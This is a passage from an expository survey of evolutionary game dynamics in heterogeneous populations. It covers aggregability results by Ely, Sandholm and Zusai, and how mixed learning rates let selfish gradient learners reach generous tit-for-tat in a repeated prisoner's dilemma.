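where b(x) is the share of the population that prefers A at x. Nothing on the right depends on who plays what, so the dynamic is aggregable. Ely and Sandholm proved this for any number of actions and a continuous range of types. The argument works because every type closes the gap to its target at the same speed, and the target depends only on the aggregate strategy. Logit players who differ in precision also meet this condition, which is why a single equation could describe them.

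The aggregate equation still differs from an average-agent model. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Whatever anyone else does, players in group 1 gain 0.4 by playing A rather than B, and players in group 2 gain 0.1 by playing B rather than A. Half the population prefers A, so b(x) is one half and the population settles with half playing A. The average gain from playing A rather than B is 0.15, so an average-agent model predicts that everyone plays A.

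Many players can also be switching actions while the aggregate strategy stays constant. Suppose that half the population plays A, but all of group 1 plays B and all of group 2 plays A, so every player has the wrong action. After one unit of time, 63% of each group has switched, but the share playing A has stayed at 50% throughout because the two flows cancel. Ely and Sandholm proved that whenever the aggregate strategy starts at an equilibrium, it stays there while players keep switching until each has the right action.

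Some questions depend on who plays what. In an auction, for example, the distribution of bids doesn't show whether the item goes to the person who values it most. Ely and Sandholm therefore also proved that an equilibrium share is stable under the aggregate equation exactly when the matching composition is stable under the full dynamic. One can find stable equilibria with the aggregate equation and then work out who plays what, because in equilibrium everyone plays their own best response.

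Differences in preference remove one difficulty with the best response dynamic. At a mixed equilibrium, identical players are all indifferent between the actions in use, so the dynamic doesn't determine which of them revising players choose. Josef Hofbauer found a game in which the population can leave such an equilibrium, move in a loop and return to it repeatedly. If preferences vary smoothly across players, hardly anyone is exactly indifferent at any moment, and each starting state leads to only one path.

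### When players with more to gain switch faster

It is a strong assumption that all players switch at the same rate. A player who loses 0.4 a day by playing the wrong action would usually switch sooner than one who loses 0.1. In most dynamics that game theorists use, the switching rate rises with the gain from switching. Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, proved that this dependence generally destroys aggregability.

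Three compositions of the two-group population show why. In each, half the population plays A, and players switch to their preferred action at a rate equal to the gain from switching.

| Who plays the wrong action | Flow from B to A | Flow from A to B | Net change in A | Net change with a common rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Half of each group | 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | +0.075 | 0 |
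| No one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If everyone starts on the wrong action, the share playing A rises from 50% to a peak of about 74% after 4.6 units of time, when most of group 1 has moved to A and most of group 2 has yet to leave it. The share then falls back to 50% as group 2 slowly moves to B. No equation for x alone could produce this path, because the share passes 60% while rising and again while falling, and such an equation allows only one direction of movement at 60%.

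The general condition takes a few lines to derive. Let gᵢ be the rate at which B players of type i switch to A, and hᵢ the rate at which A players of that type switch to B. Then

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − hᵢxᵢ = gᵢ − sᵢxᵢ

where sᵢ = gᵢ + hᵢ. Averaging over the population gives

dx/dt = ḡ − s̄x − cov(sᵢ, xᵢ)

Here ḡ and s̄ are population averages, which depend only on x if payoffs do. The covariance also depends on the composition, because it measures whether the types that switch quickly are also the types that mostly play A. In the example, it is −0.075 when everyone is wrong and +0.075 when everyone is right.

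The covariance is zero for every composition only if sᵢ is the same for all types. Players normally don't switch to an action that is worse for them, so one of gᵢ and hᵢ is zero, and sᵢ is the rate at which players of type i correct a wrong choice. Aggregability therefore requires all players to correct their mistakes at the same rate, regardless of how much payoff they lose from them. Zusai's theorem extends this condition to any number of actions, with an exception for equilibria in which the whole population plays one action.

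### A simulation with three actions

Zusai also ran agent-based simulations of a game with three actions, A, B and C. B gives a payoff of 2 against a B player, 1 against an A player and 0 against a C player. C gives 2 against C, 1 against A and 0 against B. A gives 1 plus a personal bonus against any opponent. The population had 10,000 agents with a bonus of 0.4 and 10,000 with a bonus of 0.1. At the start, 99% of the high-bonus agents played B, 99% of the low-bonus agents played C, and the rest played A. B and C each give an average payoff of 1 at that point, so the high-bonus agents gain 0.4 by switching to A and the low-bonus agents gain 0.1.

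Each run lasted 5,000 periods. In every period each agent had a 0.005 chance of revising, which makes 25 chances per agent over the run. Zusai compared five rules:

| Dynamic | What a revising agent does |
|---|---|
| Standard best response | Always switches to the best action |
| Tempered best response | Switches to the best action, more often when the gain is larger |
| Smith | Switches to any better action, more often when the gain is larger |
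| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Switches to any action that pays more than the population average, more often when the excess is larger |
| Replicator | Copies another agent, more often when the gain is larger |

In all but the standard rule, the chance of switching was basically half the payoff gain.

Under standard best response, agents of both types switched at the same rate. Under most of the other rules, the aggregate strategy mainly followed the high-bonus agents, who had more to gain. They left B faster than the low-bonus agents left C, so the path curved towards C.

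The bend can decide where the population ends up. C earns 1 plus the share playing C minus the share playing B. Under standard best response, B and C lose players equally fast, both keep earning 1, and everyone ends up playing A. Under tempered best response, C soon leads B by more than 10 percentage points. C then earns more than 1.1, so the low-bonus agents stop leaving it. The high-bonus agents keep leaving B until the lead passes 40 points, when C earns more than 1.4 and they prefer it too, so everyone ends up playing C.

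If the two types swapped starting positions, the aggregate strategy would start at the same point, but everyone would end up playing B. An average-agent model, which gives everyone a bonus of 0.25, predicts A in both cases.

A distribution model can produce this result without simulating twenty thousand agents. With two types and three actions, it has only four independent shares to track, and finite-size noise is small in a population this large. The simulation makes it easy to try a new switching rule, since only the step in which an agent revises its action has to change.

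### Leaving an equilibrium that looks stable

Zusai's two-action example has a continuous range of types. People decide whether to join a service. If a share x of the population has joined, joining pays

F(x) = (49x − 1)/20

so the service becomes more attractive as more people use it. Staying out pays w, a personal outside option that never changes. Outside options run from 0 to 3, and the share of people whose option is at most w is √(w + 1) − 1.

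When all players switch at the same rate, the aggregate equation has three resting points, at 0%, 20% and 25% membership. The points at 0% and 25% are stable, and 20% is the tipping point between them.

At 25% membership, the payoff from joining is 0.5625, and exactly a quarter of the population has an outside option worth less than that. Now suppose that the quarter with the best outside options, all worth more than 2.06, has joined. With a common rate, these members leave while an equal number of other people join, so membership stays at 25%.

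Zusai instead let people switch at a rate equal to the cube of their gain. Every member gains at least 1.5 by leaving, so they leave at a rate of at least 3.4. Nobody outside gains more than 0.5625 by joining, so they join at a rate of at most 0.18. Members therefore leave at least 19 times as fast as new ones arrive. As membership falls, joining becomes less attractive, which speeds up the departures and slows the arrivals. Once membership is below about 2%, joining would be a loss for anyone, so no one joins and the remaining members gradually leave. The aggregate share started exactly at its equilibrium, and sorting alone moved it away, without any outside shock.

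In *Distributional stability and deterministic equilibrium selection under heterogeneous evolutionary dynamics*, Zusai uses this fragility to choose between equilibria. An equilibrium share is distributionally stable if the population returns to it from every nearby share, whatever the composition. In the example, 0% is distributionally stable but 25% is not.

One way to show that an equilibrium passes is to find a critical mass, a share at which membership must fall however well or badly people have sorted themselves. A share meets this definition if, even in the best-sorted membership of that size, the least suited member would gain more by leaving than anyone could gain by joining. Zusai puts the critical mass in this example at 10%, but the payoffs meet the condition only up to about 3.5%. Membership falls below both figures, so the collapse occurs whichever is right.

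Zusai also proved that, for tempered best response in games with two actions, the aggregate share can temporarily move away from an equilibrium even if the composition is arbitrarily close to equilibrium. Aggregate data can therefore show a small fluctuation while the population is settling down.

### Equilibria and their stability in potential games

Much of the standard theory still applies to the composition as a whole. If every player is already playing their best action, nobody switches under any dynamic in which players leave an action only for a better one, so an equilibrium composition does not change in any game. If the share of players choosing each action matches equilibrium but the wrong players are choosing them, the shares may still change.

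Stability requires further conditions, and the best results are for potential games. A potential game has a single function of the population's state, called the potential, whose slope in the direction of each action is that action's payoff. When a few players move from a worse action to a better one, the potential rises. Every game with two actions is a potential game, and so are congestion games, in which people choose among roads or other facilities that slow down with use.

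If a game with common payoffs has a potential, it still has one when players' preferences differ by a fixed personal amount for each action. The new potential is the old one plus the population's average personal payoff from its chosen actions. In the example with two groups, payoffs don't depend on what others do, so the potential is just the personal part. Measured as the average gain from choosing the preferred action over the other, it is 0 when everyone plays the action they like less and 0.25 when everyone plays the one they prefer. The potential rises throughout, while the share playing A climbs to 74% and then falls back to its starting value.

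Zusai considered all dynamics in which players stop switching actions only at best responses and each type moves, on balance, towards higher-payoff actions. Under any of these dynamics, the potential rises until the population reaches an equilibrium. A composition at a strict local peak of the potential is locally stable, meaning that the population returns to it from any composition close enough. An isolated equilibrium is locally stable only if it is such a peak. The locally stable equilibria are the same under all of these dynamics, and they match the stable points of the simple aggregate equation.

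The set of starting points that lead to each equilibrium changes. In the membership example, the potential has local peaks of 1.330 at 25% membership with the right members and 1.333 with no members. With the wrong 25% as members, the potential is only 0.77, and an upward path from there can lead to either peak. The aggregate equation does not capture this because it has only one state for 25% membership, whether the population is at equilibrium or far from it.

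If there is only one equilibrium, the initial composition affects the path the population takes but not where it ends up. Zusai's example is an industry in which firms have different fixed costs and each new entrant lowers everyone's profit. The number of firms may overshoot or reverse direction along the way, but it ends at the same level under all these dynamics, wherever it starts.

That also makes some policies safer than others. A planner who wants a certain number of drivers on a road could impose the highest possible toll whenever there are too many and the largest possible subsidy whenever there are too few. This is the fastest method when drivers are identical, but Zusai argues that when their preferences differ, it could distort the mix of drivers on the road badly enough to cause large swings. A toll equal to the harm that one more driver does to the others changes smoothly, and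 the planner can set it without knowing each driver's preferences. It leads to the best outcome if more traffic always makes a road worse.

Zusai's *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* shows that the results on potential games still hold when different types use different switching rules. For imitation, the stability proof covers players who copy others of their own type. It can fail if they copy anyone in the population, because an action that gives one player a high payoff may give a low one to the player who copies it.

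Copying across types can also break aggregability when everyone revises at the same rate. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi (2026), in *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators*, studied players with different payoffs who revise one at a time, in random order. Conformists choose A when enough others do, nonconformists choose it when few enough others do, and imitators copy whoever earns the most. One equation for the share playing A was enough with only conformists and nonconformists, but not after imitators were added.

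In their example of people enrolling for a flu shot, the same enrolled share can lead imitators to enroll or not, depending on who has enrolled. Suppose 10% have enrolled, and the highest payoff among those who haven't is 0.80. If the enrolled include someone of the type that likes enrolling most at that level, that person's payoff is 0.92, and imitators enroll. If all of the enrolled have the conformists' payoffs, they get 0.70 each, and imitators don't enroll.

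Simulated enrollment could fluctuate indefinitely in a population of 100, but the fluctuations shrank with 200 people and again with 400. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi proved that the fluctuations vanish as the population grows, and that the limiting equations for the whole composition always settle at an equilibrium. A distribution model therefore works for large populations of this kind, even though an equation for the share alone does not.

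### Lasting preferences and fresh shocks

Economists often model differences between people as random shocks, as in logit choice. Each time a person makes a choice, they draw a new personal payoff for every option from a common distribution and take the option with the highest payoff. Each draw is independent of earlier ones, so the people in such a model have no lasting differences in taste.

When all players have the same switching rate, lasting preferences and fresh shocks with the same distribution lead to the same aggregate behavior. The same share of revising players prefers A in both cases, so both populations follow dx/dt = b(x) − x. Ely and Sandholm's theorem implies that no one could distinguish such populations from aggregate data.

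When switching depends on the gain, the two populations behave differently. Give the two-group example fresh shocks, so that at every chance to revise a player is equally likely to gain 0.4 from A or 0.1 from B. Players on B now leave at an average rate of 0.2, and players on A leave at 0.05, so

dx/dt = 0.2(1 − x) − 0.05x

and the share playing A settles at 80%. With lasting preferences it settles at 50%. People with lasting preferences stop moving when they have the right action, and from then on it makes no difference how strongly they prefer it. People with fresh shocks never finish sorting, and strong reasons to play A keep moving them more often than weak reasons to play B. In terms of the covariance formula, fresh shocks set the covariance to zero, since a player's present action carries no information about their next taste.

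An analyst who sees only the aggregate share can badly mispredict the effect of a policy. Suppose the share playing A has been 50% for years, and the analyst assumes fresh shocks. To explain the even split, the analyst must also assume equally strong tastes for A and B, say 0.25 each. The government then plans to pay 0.2 to anyone who plays B. In the analyst's model, the gain from A falls to 0.05, the gain from B rises to 0.45, and the share playing A falls to 10%. In the real population, group 1 still gains 0.2 from A, so nobody switches and the share stays at 50%.

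This is a practical problem because data that follow individuals are often unavailable. In *A mapping of labor mobility costs in the developing world*, Artuc, Lederman and Porto estimated the cost to workers of changing industries. Few developing countries have data that track workers over time, so they chose the costs that made a model of job changes match the observed shifts in each industry's employment. According to Zusai, Artuc, Lederman and Porto's own tests on American data showed that estimates from aggregate data are biased if differences between workers persist and switching is costly.

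An economist who treats lasting differences in preference as shocks drawn afresh at each choice would predict the wrong path, even if they knew the payoffs, the distribution of preferences and the switching rule exactly. The prediction can be wrong about the direction of change and the final outcome as well as the speed. A correct forecast also requires knowing what share of players with each preference currently uses each strategy, which aggregate shares don't reveal.

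Data on individuals can reveal whether preferences last. *The Dynamics of Internal Migration* (Howard and Shao, 2026) reports that the rate of migration between states over t years is proportional to the square root of t. The four-year rate is therefore twice the one-year rate, whereas it would be nearly four times the one-year rate if people drew new tastes each year and seldom moved. An earlier version, *Internal Migration and the Microfoundations of Gravity*, connects this pattern with return migration, which makes up a disproportionate share of moves. Someone who leaves and returns within four years can count as a mover in the one-year rate but not in the four-year rate.

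Howard and Shao's model gives people persistent preferences for places, with similar preferences for places near each other. It reproduces the square-root pattern, which simple models of moving costs struggle to do, and it makes different predictions from those models about how populations adjust over time and in the long run. The populations of two regions could be constant because people are content where they are, or because equal numbers are still moving each way to places they prefer. A new tax or a factory closure would affect the two cases differently.

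## Learners of different speeds in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Players with lasting preferences change their behaviour at different speeds when they have different amounts to gain. Players can also differ only in how fast they learn. After the same disappointing experience, one changes their behaviour a lot and another only a little. An average-agent model gives both the average learning rate. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of selfish learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, this substitution changes the prediction from almost full cooperation to almost full defection.

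In each round, two agents decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. An agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other a larger benefit b. An agent that defects avoids this loss whatever the other does, so in a single round selfish agents both defect and earn nothing, although each would have earned b − c if both had cooperated. Over many rounds, agents can reward cooperation and punish defection, so cooperating can be in an agent's own interest.

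### Strategies that depend on the other agent's last move

The agents use reactive strategies, which Nowak and Sigmund studied in *The evolution of stochastic strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1990). A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities. Reciprocity, p, is the chance of cooperating after the other agent cooperated, and forgiveness, q, is the chance of cooperating after the other agent defected.

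| Strategy | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | between 0 and 1 |

The difference r = p − q measures how responsive a strategy is. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, while the two unconditional strategies have r = 0.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which agents 1 and 2 cooperate in the long run. Agent 1 cooperates with probability q₁ after a defection and with r₁ added to that after a cooperation, and the same goes for agent 2, so

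x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂ and x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Solving these two equations and putting the answers into agent 1's payoff per round, bx₂ − cx₁, gives

π = [b(q₂ + r₂q₁) − c(q₁ + r₁q₂)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The formula fails for two perfect tit-for-tat players, who would repeat their opening moves forever. Wolfe and Plotkin therefore keep both probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to a small rate of mistakes.

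The equation for x₂ implies that if agent 1 cooperates in one extra round, agent 2 cooperates in r₂ extra rounds on average. Agent 1 loses c and gains br₂, so cooperating more raises its payoff only if r₂ exceeds c/b. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, an extra cooperation against an opponent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 loses agent 1 0.5 and gains it 0.8. Against a more forgiving opponent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, it gains only 0.2, so a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate.

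Generous tit-for-tat with q = 1 − c/b has a responsiveness of c/b, which is exactly the threshold, so all opponents earn the same payoff against it whatever they do.

### Learning by small steps

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents learn by gradient ascent. At every step, an agent works out which small change in its p and q would raise its payoff fastest, and moves in that direction by an amount proportional to its learning rate η. It has no foresight and doesn't copy anyone. In terms of the cooperation shares, the two slopes are

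∂π/∂p₁ = (br₂ − c) · x₂ / (1 − r₁r₂)

∂π/∂q₁ = (br₂ − c) · (1 − x₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

Both slopes have the sign of br₂ − c, so an agent raises both probabilities against a responsive opponent and lowers them against an unresponsive one. Reciprocity matters only after the opponent has cooperated, so its slope is proportional to x₂. Forgiveness matters only after the opponent has defected, so its slope is proportional to 1 − x₂. Dividing by 1 − r₁r₂ accounts for the chain of further cooperation that one extra cooperation prompts.

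If all agents are identical, each agent is as responsive as its opponent. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (LaPorte and Nowak, 2023) describes the consequences in a closely related model of evolution. Wherever p − q is above c/b, p and q both rise, and the population ends up at a form of generous tit-for-tat. Everywhere else, both fall and cooperation disappears. The population never crosses from one region to the other.

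### Two populations with the same average learning rate

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with b = 1 and c = 1/2. They drew each agent's starting p and q uniformly from the allowed range, so the average agent started at p = q = 1/2, with no responsiveness, and only about one agent in eight started above the threshold. In each step, every agent played all the others, and then all of them updated at once. Only the starting values were random.

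In one population, every agent had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread uniformly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same mean of 0.2. The common-rate population ended up always defecting, which earns each agent about 0.0005 per round. The mixed-rate population approached generous tit-for-tat, with p = 0.999 and q = 0.499, which earns each agent 0.499. Each agent would earn 0.4995 under universal cooperation, but that is vulnerable to agents who learn to exploit it.

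Both populations became less forgiving at first. Wolfe and Plotkin calculated that, against the random starting population, the slopes of p and q are negative for every strategy. At p = q = 1/2 each slope is −0.25, so in one step both probabilities fall by almost 0.1 for an agent with a learning rate of 0.39 and by 0.0025 for an agent with a rate of 0.01. If the slopes didn't change, the fast agent would reach minimum forgiveness in six steps, and by then the slow agent's probabilities would have fallen by 0.015.

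The slopes change because the fast learners soon defect almost all the time. Against a population of defectors, x₂ is close to zero and reciprocity hardly matters, so forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. An agent with a learning rate of 0.01 that still has q = 1/2 at that point takes 100 steps to reach minimum forgiveness, and its reciprocity falls by only 0.0005 in that time. Slow learners that began with a high p therefore do most of their learning after the period when learning would have destroyed it. In the common-rate population, no agent learns slowly enough for this to happen.

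When every agent has reached minimum forgiveness, the common-rate population has the higher average reciprocity. The mixed-rate population has more agents at always defect, but its most reciprocal agents have a higher p than any agent in the common-rate population. Only the mixed-rate population goes on to cooperate, so comparing the averages gives the wrong prediction.

### Why a few highly reciprocal agents count for so much

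With everyone at minimum forgiveness, an agent's responsiveness s is its p minus ε. The slope of p for an agent with responsiveness s₁ is ε times the population average of

(bs − c)(s + 1) / (1 − s₁s)²

where s is the opponent's responsiveness. The table gives the value of this expression for b = 1 and c = 1/2.

| Opponent's responsiveness | Agent with s₁ = 0 | Agent with s₁ = 0.5 | Agent with s₁ = 0.9 |
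|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | −0.26 | −0.36 | −0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 2.51 | 21.05 |

Two agents with responsiveness 0.9 sustain long runs of mutual cooperation once one of them cooperates, so each gains a lot from becoming slightly more reciprocal. One similar opponent affects such an agent more than 42 pure defectors do, so its reciprocity rises even if only 3% of the population resembles it and the rest always defect. For two agents with responsiveness 0.7 the value is 1.31, and such agents would have to make up more than a quarter of the population to keep their reciprocity from falling.

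The same expression contains a Jensen gap. For an agent at always defect, s₁ is zero and the expression reduces to (s − ½)(s + 1), a curve whose second derivative is 2. If responsiveness has mean m and variance v, the population average is exactly

(m − ½)(m + 1) + v

so the variance counts directly in favour of cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin give an example distribution with a mean of 0.44 and a variance of 0.088. A population of identical agents at the mean would give an always-defector a value of −0.087 and slide into defection, while the actual distribution gives about +0.001, enough to make even always-defectors more reciprocal.

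This phase is slow because opponents who almost never cooperate give little opportunity to reciprocate. After about 4,500 steps, the mixed-rate population had a cluster of agents near tit-for-tat. These agents gain by forgiving one another, and they began to do so while others were still always defecting, which changed the defectors' incentives. An always-defector has a reciprocity slope of 0.06 against an opponent with p = 1 and q = 0.3, but −0.0005 against another always-defector, so one forgiving opponent outweighs about 120 defectors. By step 5,800 every agent had maximum reciprocity, and forgiveness averaged 0.41.

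Average forgiveness then rose towards 0.5. When it got there, a few of the most forgiving agents learned that they could defect with little risk of punishment and lowered their reciprocity. The others became less forgiving in response, which made exploitation less profitable, and all but one of the exploiters went back to reciprocating.

The last exploiter was still at p = 0.68 when the run ended after 25,000 steps. To see how the population would develop, Wolfe and Plotkin continued with a weighted sample of 125 agents, including the exploiter, for ten billion more steps at a hundred times the learning rates. The exploiter's reciprocity rose to 0.999 and everyone's forgiveness came close to 0.499. This suggests that the population approaches generous tit-for-tat very slowly, although the faster learning may have changed the path.

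### Changing the rates halfway, and disturbing the outcome

If slow learners matter because they preserve reciprocity during the collapse, the mix of learning rates should stop mattering once the collapse is over. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by swapping the rates when all agents had reached minimum forgiveness. When they gave the mixed-rate agents one common rate, the population still reached generous tit-for-tat, provided that rate was low enough. When they gave the common-rate agents varied rates, the population still ended in defection. These results rule out explanations in which the mix of speeds acts mainly during the later climb.

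Mixed learning rates matter again if something disturbs the cooperative population. Generous tit-for-tat is a resting point, but it isn't stable in the usual sense, because every agent's responsiveness is exactly at the threshold c/b. If all agents become more forgiving by one millionth, their responsiveness falls slightly below c/b, so they all have a reason to cooperate less. With a common learning rate, the agents stay identical and move together into defection. With different rates, they separate at the first step. They also drift away from generous tit-for-tat at first, but the slow learners keep their high reciprocity, and the population recovers through oscillations that die out.

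Wolfe and Plotkin also tested 500 random disturbances for each kind of population, using 250 agents. In each run they picked a random fraction of the agents, from 1% to all of them, and moved each one a random distance of up to 0.01 in a random direction. In the mixed-rate populations every agent returned to maximum reciprocity in every run, while in the common-rate populations none ever did.

The proof that agents with a common learning rate cannot recover covers only disturbances that move all the agents to the same strategy and lower their responsiveness below c/b. It also requires that the learning rate not be too large. For b = 1 and c = 1/2 the limit on the rate is 0.25, so the simulated rate of 0.2 is low enough. For disturbances that affect agents unequally, the evidence is the 500 simulation runs.

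### Variance, payoffs and population size

The results so far compare identical learning rates with one particular amount of variation. Wolfe and Plotkin then varied the spread of learning rates while keeping the mean at 0.2. The spreads ranged from every agent at 0.2, through a uniform distribution, to half the agents at 0.01 and half at 0.39. For each spread, they tried a range of benefit-to-cost ratios and populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, with 25 starting populations for every combination.

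Cooperation became more common as b/c increased, which fits the threshold, since a larger benefit makes it worth cooperating with less responsive opponents. No amount of variation in learning rates produced cooperation at some low ratios, while at some intermediate ratios populations cooperated only if the rates varied enough.

The outcome was much more predictable in the larger populations. A small population may or may not contain a slow learner with high reciprocity, but the proportion of such agents is nearly the same in every large population.

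Wolfe and Plotkin's distribution model gives the same result without simulating individual agents. They ran it with 100 learning rates and 2,500 strategies for each, all equally common at the start. The population moved to generous tit-for-tat when the rates were evenly spaced from 0.01 to 0.39, and to always defect when all 100 rates were set to 0.2.

The error therefore comes from replacing the learning rates with their mean, not from the large-population limit. The common-rate version keeps the full spread of strategies but makes this replacement, and it predicts the wrong outcome for the mixed population. The distribution model can replace the simulation, but it doesn't reduce the computation. It tracks 250,000 shares, while the simulation tracks 5,000 changing numbers, a p and a q for each agent.

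### What the theorems leave open

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population at minimum forgiveness will end in defection if its distribution of reciprocity meets one condition, and will reach tit-for-tat if the distribution meets another and forgiveness stays at its minimum. Neither simulated population met either condition when it reached minimum forgiveness. The common-rate population met the condition for defection by step 1,900, which guaranteed that outcome. The mixed-rate population never met the condition for tit-for-tat, because its agents started to forgive first.

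The restriction to minimum forgiveness is also unrealistic for any population on its way to cooperation. Once every agent's responsiveness exceeds c/b, every agent gains by forgiving, and the population must leave the region that the theorem describes. Wolfe and Plotkin support the climb from there to generous tit-for-tat with simulations and plots of the slopes, but they do not prove it. They did prove that, among populations with maximum reciprocity, generous tit-for-tat is the only one in which no agent has an incentive to change its forgiveness. Even the existence of a unique solution to the continuous-time equation is an open question.

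A memory-one strategy can depend on the agent's own last move as well as the other player's, so it has four probabilities instead of the two in a reactive strategy. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, studied how a population of nearly identical agents changes when it uses these strategies. With reactive strategies, the two probabilities of such a population always rise or fall together. On a grid of 6,561 memory-one strategies, with c/b at 0.1, all four probabilities rose at 1,424 points and all four fell at 3,269, and at nearly all the others some rose while others fell. The argument about slow learners relies on a single threshold and may not carry over to memory-one strategies.

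### Randomness in place of lasting differences

Agents in this game can learn to cooperate even when they all learn at the same rate. Wolfe and Plotkin gave every agent the same rate and added a small random shock to each update, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in one run and 0.05 in another. Both populations settled close to generous tit-for-tat. The shocks have a mean of zero, so they don't change an agent's average update, but they keep strategies spread out, so the population can contain the few highly reciprocal agents it needs to cooperate. A distribution model could represent such shocks with a diffusion term.

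Noisy learners did worse in isolated pairs than in populations. Of 1,000 pairs, 98.9% were cooperating less than 5% of the time by step 1,240. The noise in that test had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the pairs differed from the populations in noise level as well as in the number of learners.

McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, found that cooperation can also emerge when all agents learn at the same rate. They simulated 1,000 gradient learners with memory-one strategies in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1. When each agent kept the same partner throughout, average payoffs fell to slightly above 1 in all 100 runs. When agents were given a new random partner before every update, average payoffs dipped at first, then climbed to 3 as the whole population came to cooperate. Although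 the agents shared a learning rate, their histories differed because they had met different partners.

The agents with changing partners learned to take turns defecting in a version of the game where this pays better than steady cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues also analysed an infinite population and found that the number of updates each agent needs to reach the best outcome stays finite however many agents there are.

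These results limit what Wolfe and Plotkin's comparison can show. Cooperation among selfish learners doesn't imply that their learning rates differ. A model with one learning rate and no randomness could also fail for a real population whose learners all have the same speed, if they learn from noisy experience.

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion about noise with just two agents. Their agents use temporal-difference learning, in which each agent estimates the long-run value of each action, given what both agents did in the previous round. After every round, it adjusts its estimate for the action it took by comparing it with what happened. An agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability ε it acts at random. Both agents have the same learning rate.

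Three pairs of strategies can be stable under this kind of learning. In one, both agents always defect. In another, called grim trigger, they cooperate only after a round in which both cooperated. In the third, called win-stay, lose-shift, they cooperate after a round in which both cooperated or both defected. Only win-stay, lose-shift reliably sustains cooperation, because it lets the agents recover from a random defection.

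Barfuss and Meylahn first removed the noise by letting each agent update towards the exact average result of its current strategy. From random starting estimates, these deterministic learners reached win-stay, lose-shift at most 40–50% of the time. They then had the agents learn from a finite batch of rounds, as real learners must. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80% of 1,000 simulated pairs reached win-stay, lose-shift, and for many other settings the share was close to 100%. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that random fluctuations push agents out of the other two patterns more easily than out of win-stay, lose-shift. Not all noise helped, since agents that acted at random 30% of the time cooperated little.

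Both models underestimate cooperation, but they average away different things. Barfuss and Meylahn's deterministic learners average over an agent's own experiences, which removes the noise that lets pairs escape from bad outcomes. Wolfe and Plotkin's common-rate model averages over lasting differences between agents, which removes a reserve of old strategies.

### Cooperation that only looks permanent

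A deterministic approximation can also go wrong inside a single learner. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two agents who play a prisoner's dilemma without remembering earlier moves. Each agent keeps one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, chooses between them by the logit rule, and updates only the estimate for the action it just took. An agent that mostly cooperates therefore learns slowly about defecting.

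Earlier equations for this algorithm assumed that both estimates update at every step, and therefore at the same speed. Those equations describe modified versions of the algorithm, in which agents correct for how often they take each action or learn from very large batches. Agents using the unmodified algorithm can cooperate for so long that the cooperation looks stable. Goll and colleagues built an equation that includes the update frequencies, and it shows that this cooperation is temporary. For some settings, their agents never settle and keep oscillating.

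A simulation that ends while agents are cooperating doesn't prove that they will continue. Wolfe and Plotkin have further evidence that cooperation lasts, since generous tit-for-tat is an exact fixed point of the equations, the ten-billion-step continuation moved towards it, and populations returned to it after being disturbed. But their main run stopped while the population was still changing.

### Who learns slowly

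Slow learners in the mixed-rate population benefit everyone, since all agents earn the same at generous tit-for-tat. In other games, a lasting difference in how players learn can favour one side. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied pairs of players who occasionally compare their current action with the alternative and switch with a logit probability. The players differ in how sensitive they are to payoffs, which is equivalent to differing in precision.

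In most one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the more sensitive player defects more often and earns more. When Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve, it kept increasing, and average payoffs declined as more players learned to defect. In a snowdrift game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, the less sensitive player can come out ahead. In their example, a player facing a defector gets 0.1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A player with a sensitivity of 2 mistakenly defects 45% of the time when it gets the chance. The more sensitive opponent then switches to cooperating, and the less sensitive player earns 1.5. Couto and colleagues compare this with the red-king effect in biology, where the slower-evolving of two species can gain the advantage.

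Noise of this kind differs from a low learning rate, since Wolfe and Plotkin's slow learners never make mistakes about which direction is better. Their learning rates are also fixed for life, so the simulations don't show whether a population would keep its slow learners if the rates could evolve.

Cooperation also depends on which agents are slow. In *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024) simulated networks of about 100 agents, with six neighbours each on average, in which agents copy successful neighbours and each agent has its own update rate. Of the four network types tested, scale-free networks, in which a few hubs have many neighbours, needed the highest benefit-to-cost ratio for cooperation when all agents updated equally often. They needed the lowest, below six, when each agent's update rate was inversely proportional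 to its number of neighbours. A slow-updating hub that starts to cooperate stays cooperative long enough for its neighbours to copy it. When hubs updated faster than other agents, cooperation was harder than with equal rates.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, learning rates were independent of starting strategies, so some slow learners began with high reciprocity. If all the slow learners had begun near the always-defect strategy, they would have had no reciprocity to preserve, even with the same mean and variance of learning rates. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing the joint distribution of learning rates and starting strategies.

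## People with different thresholds for joining a collective action

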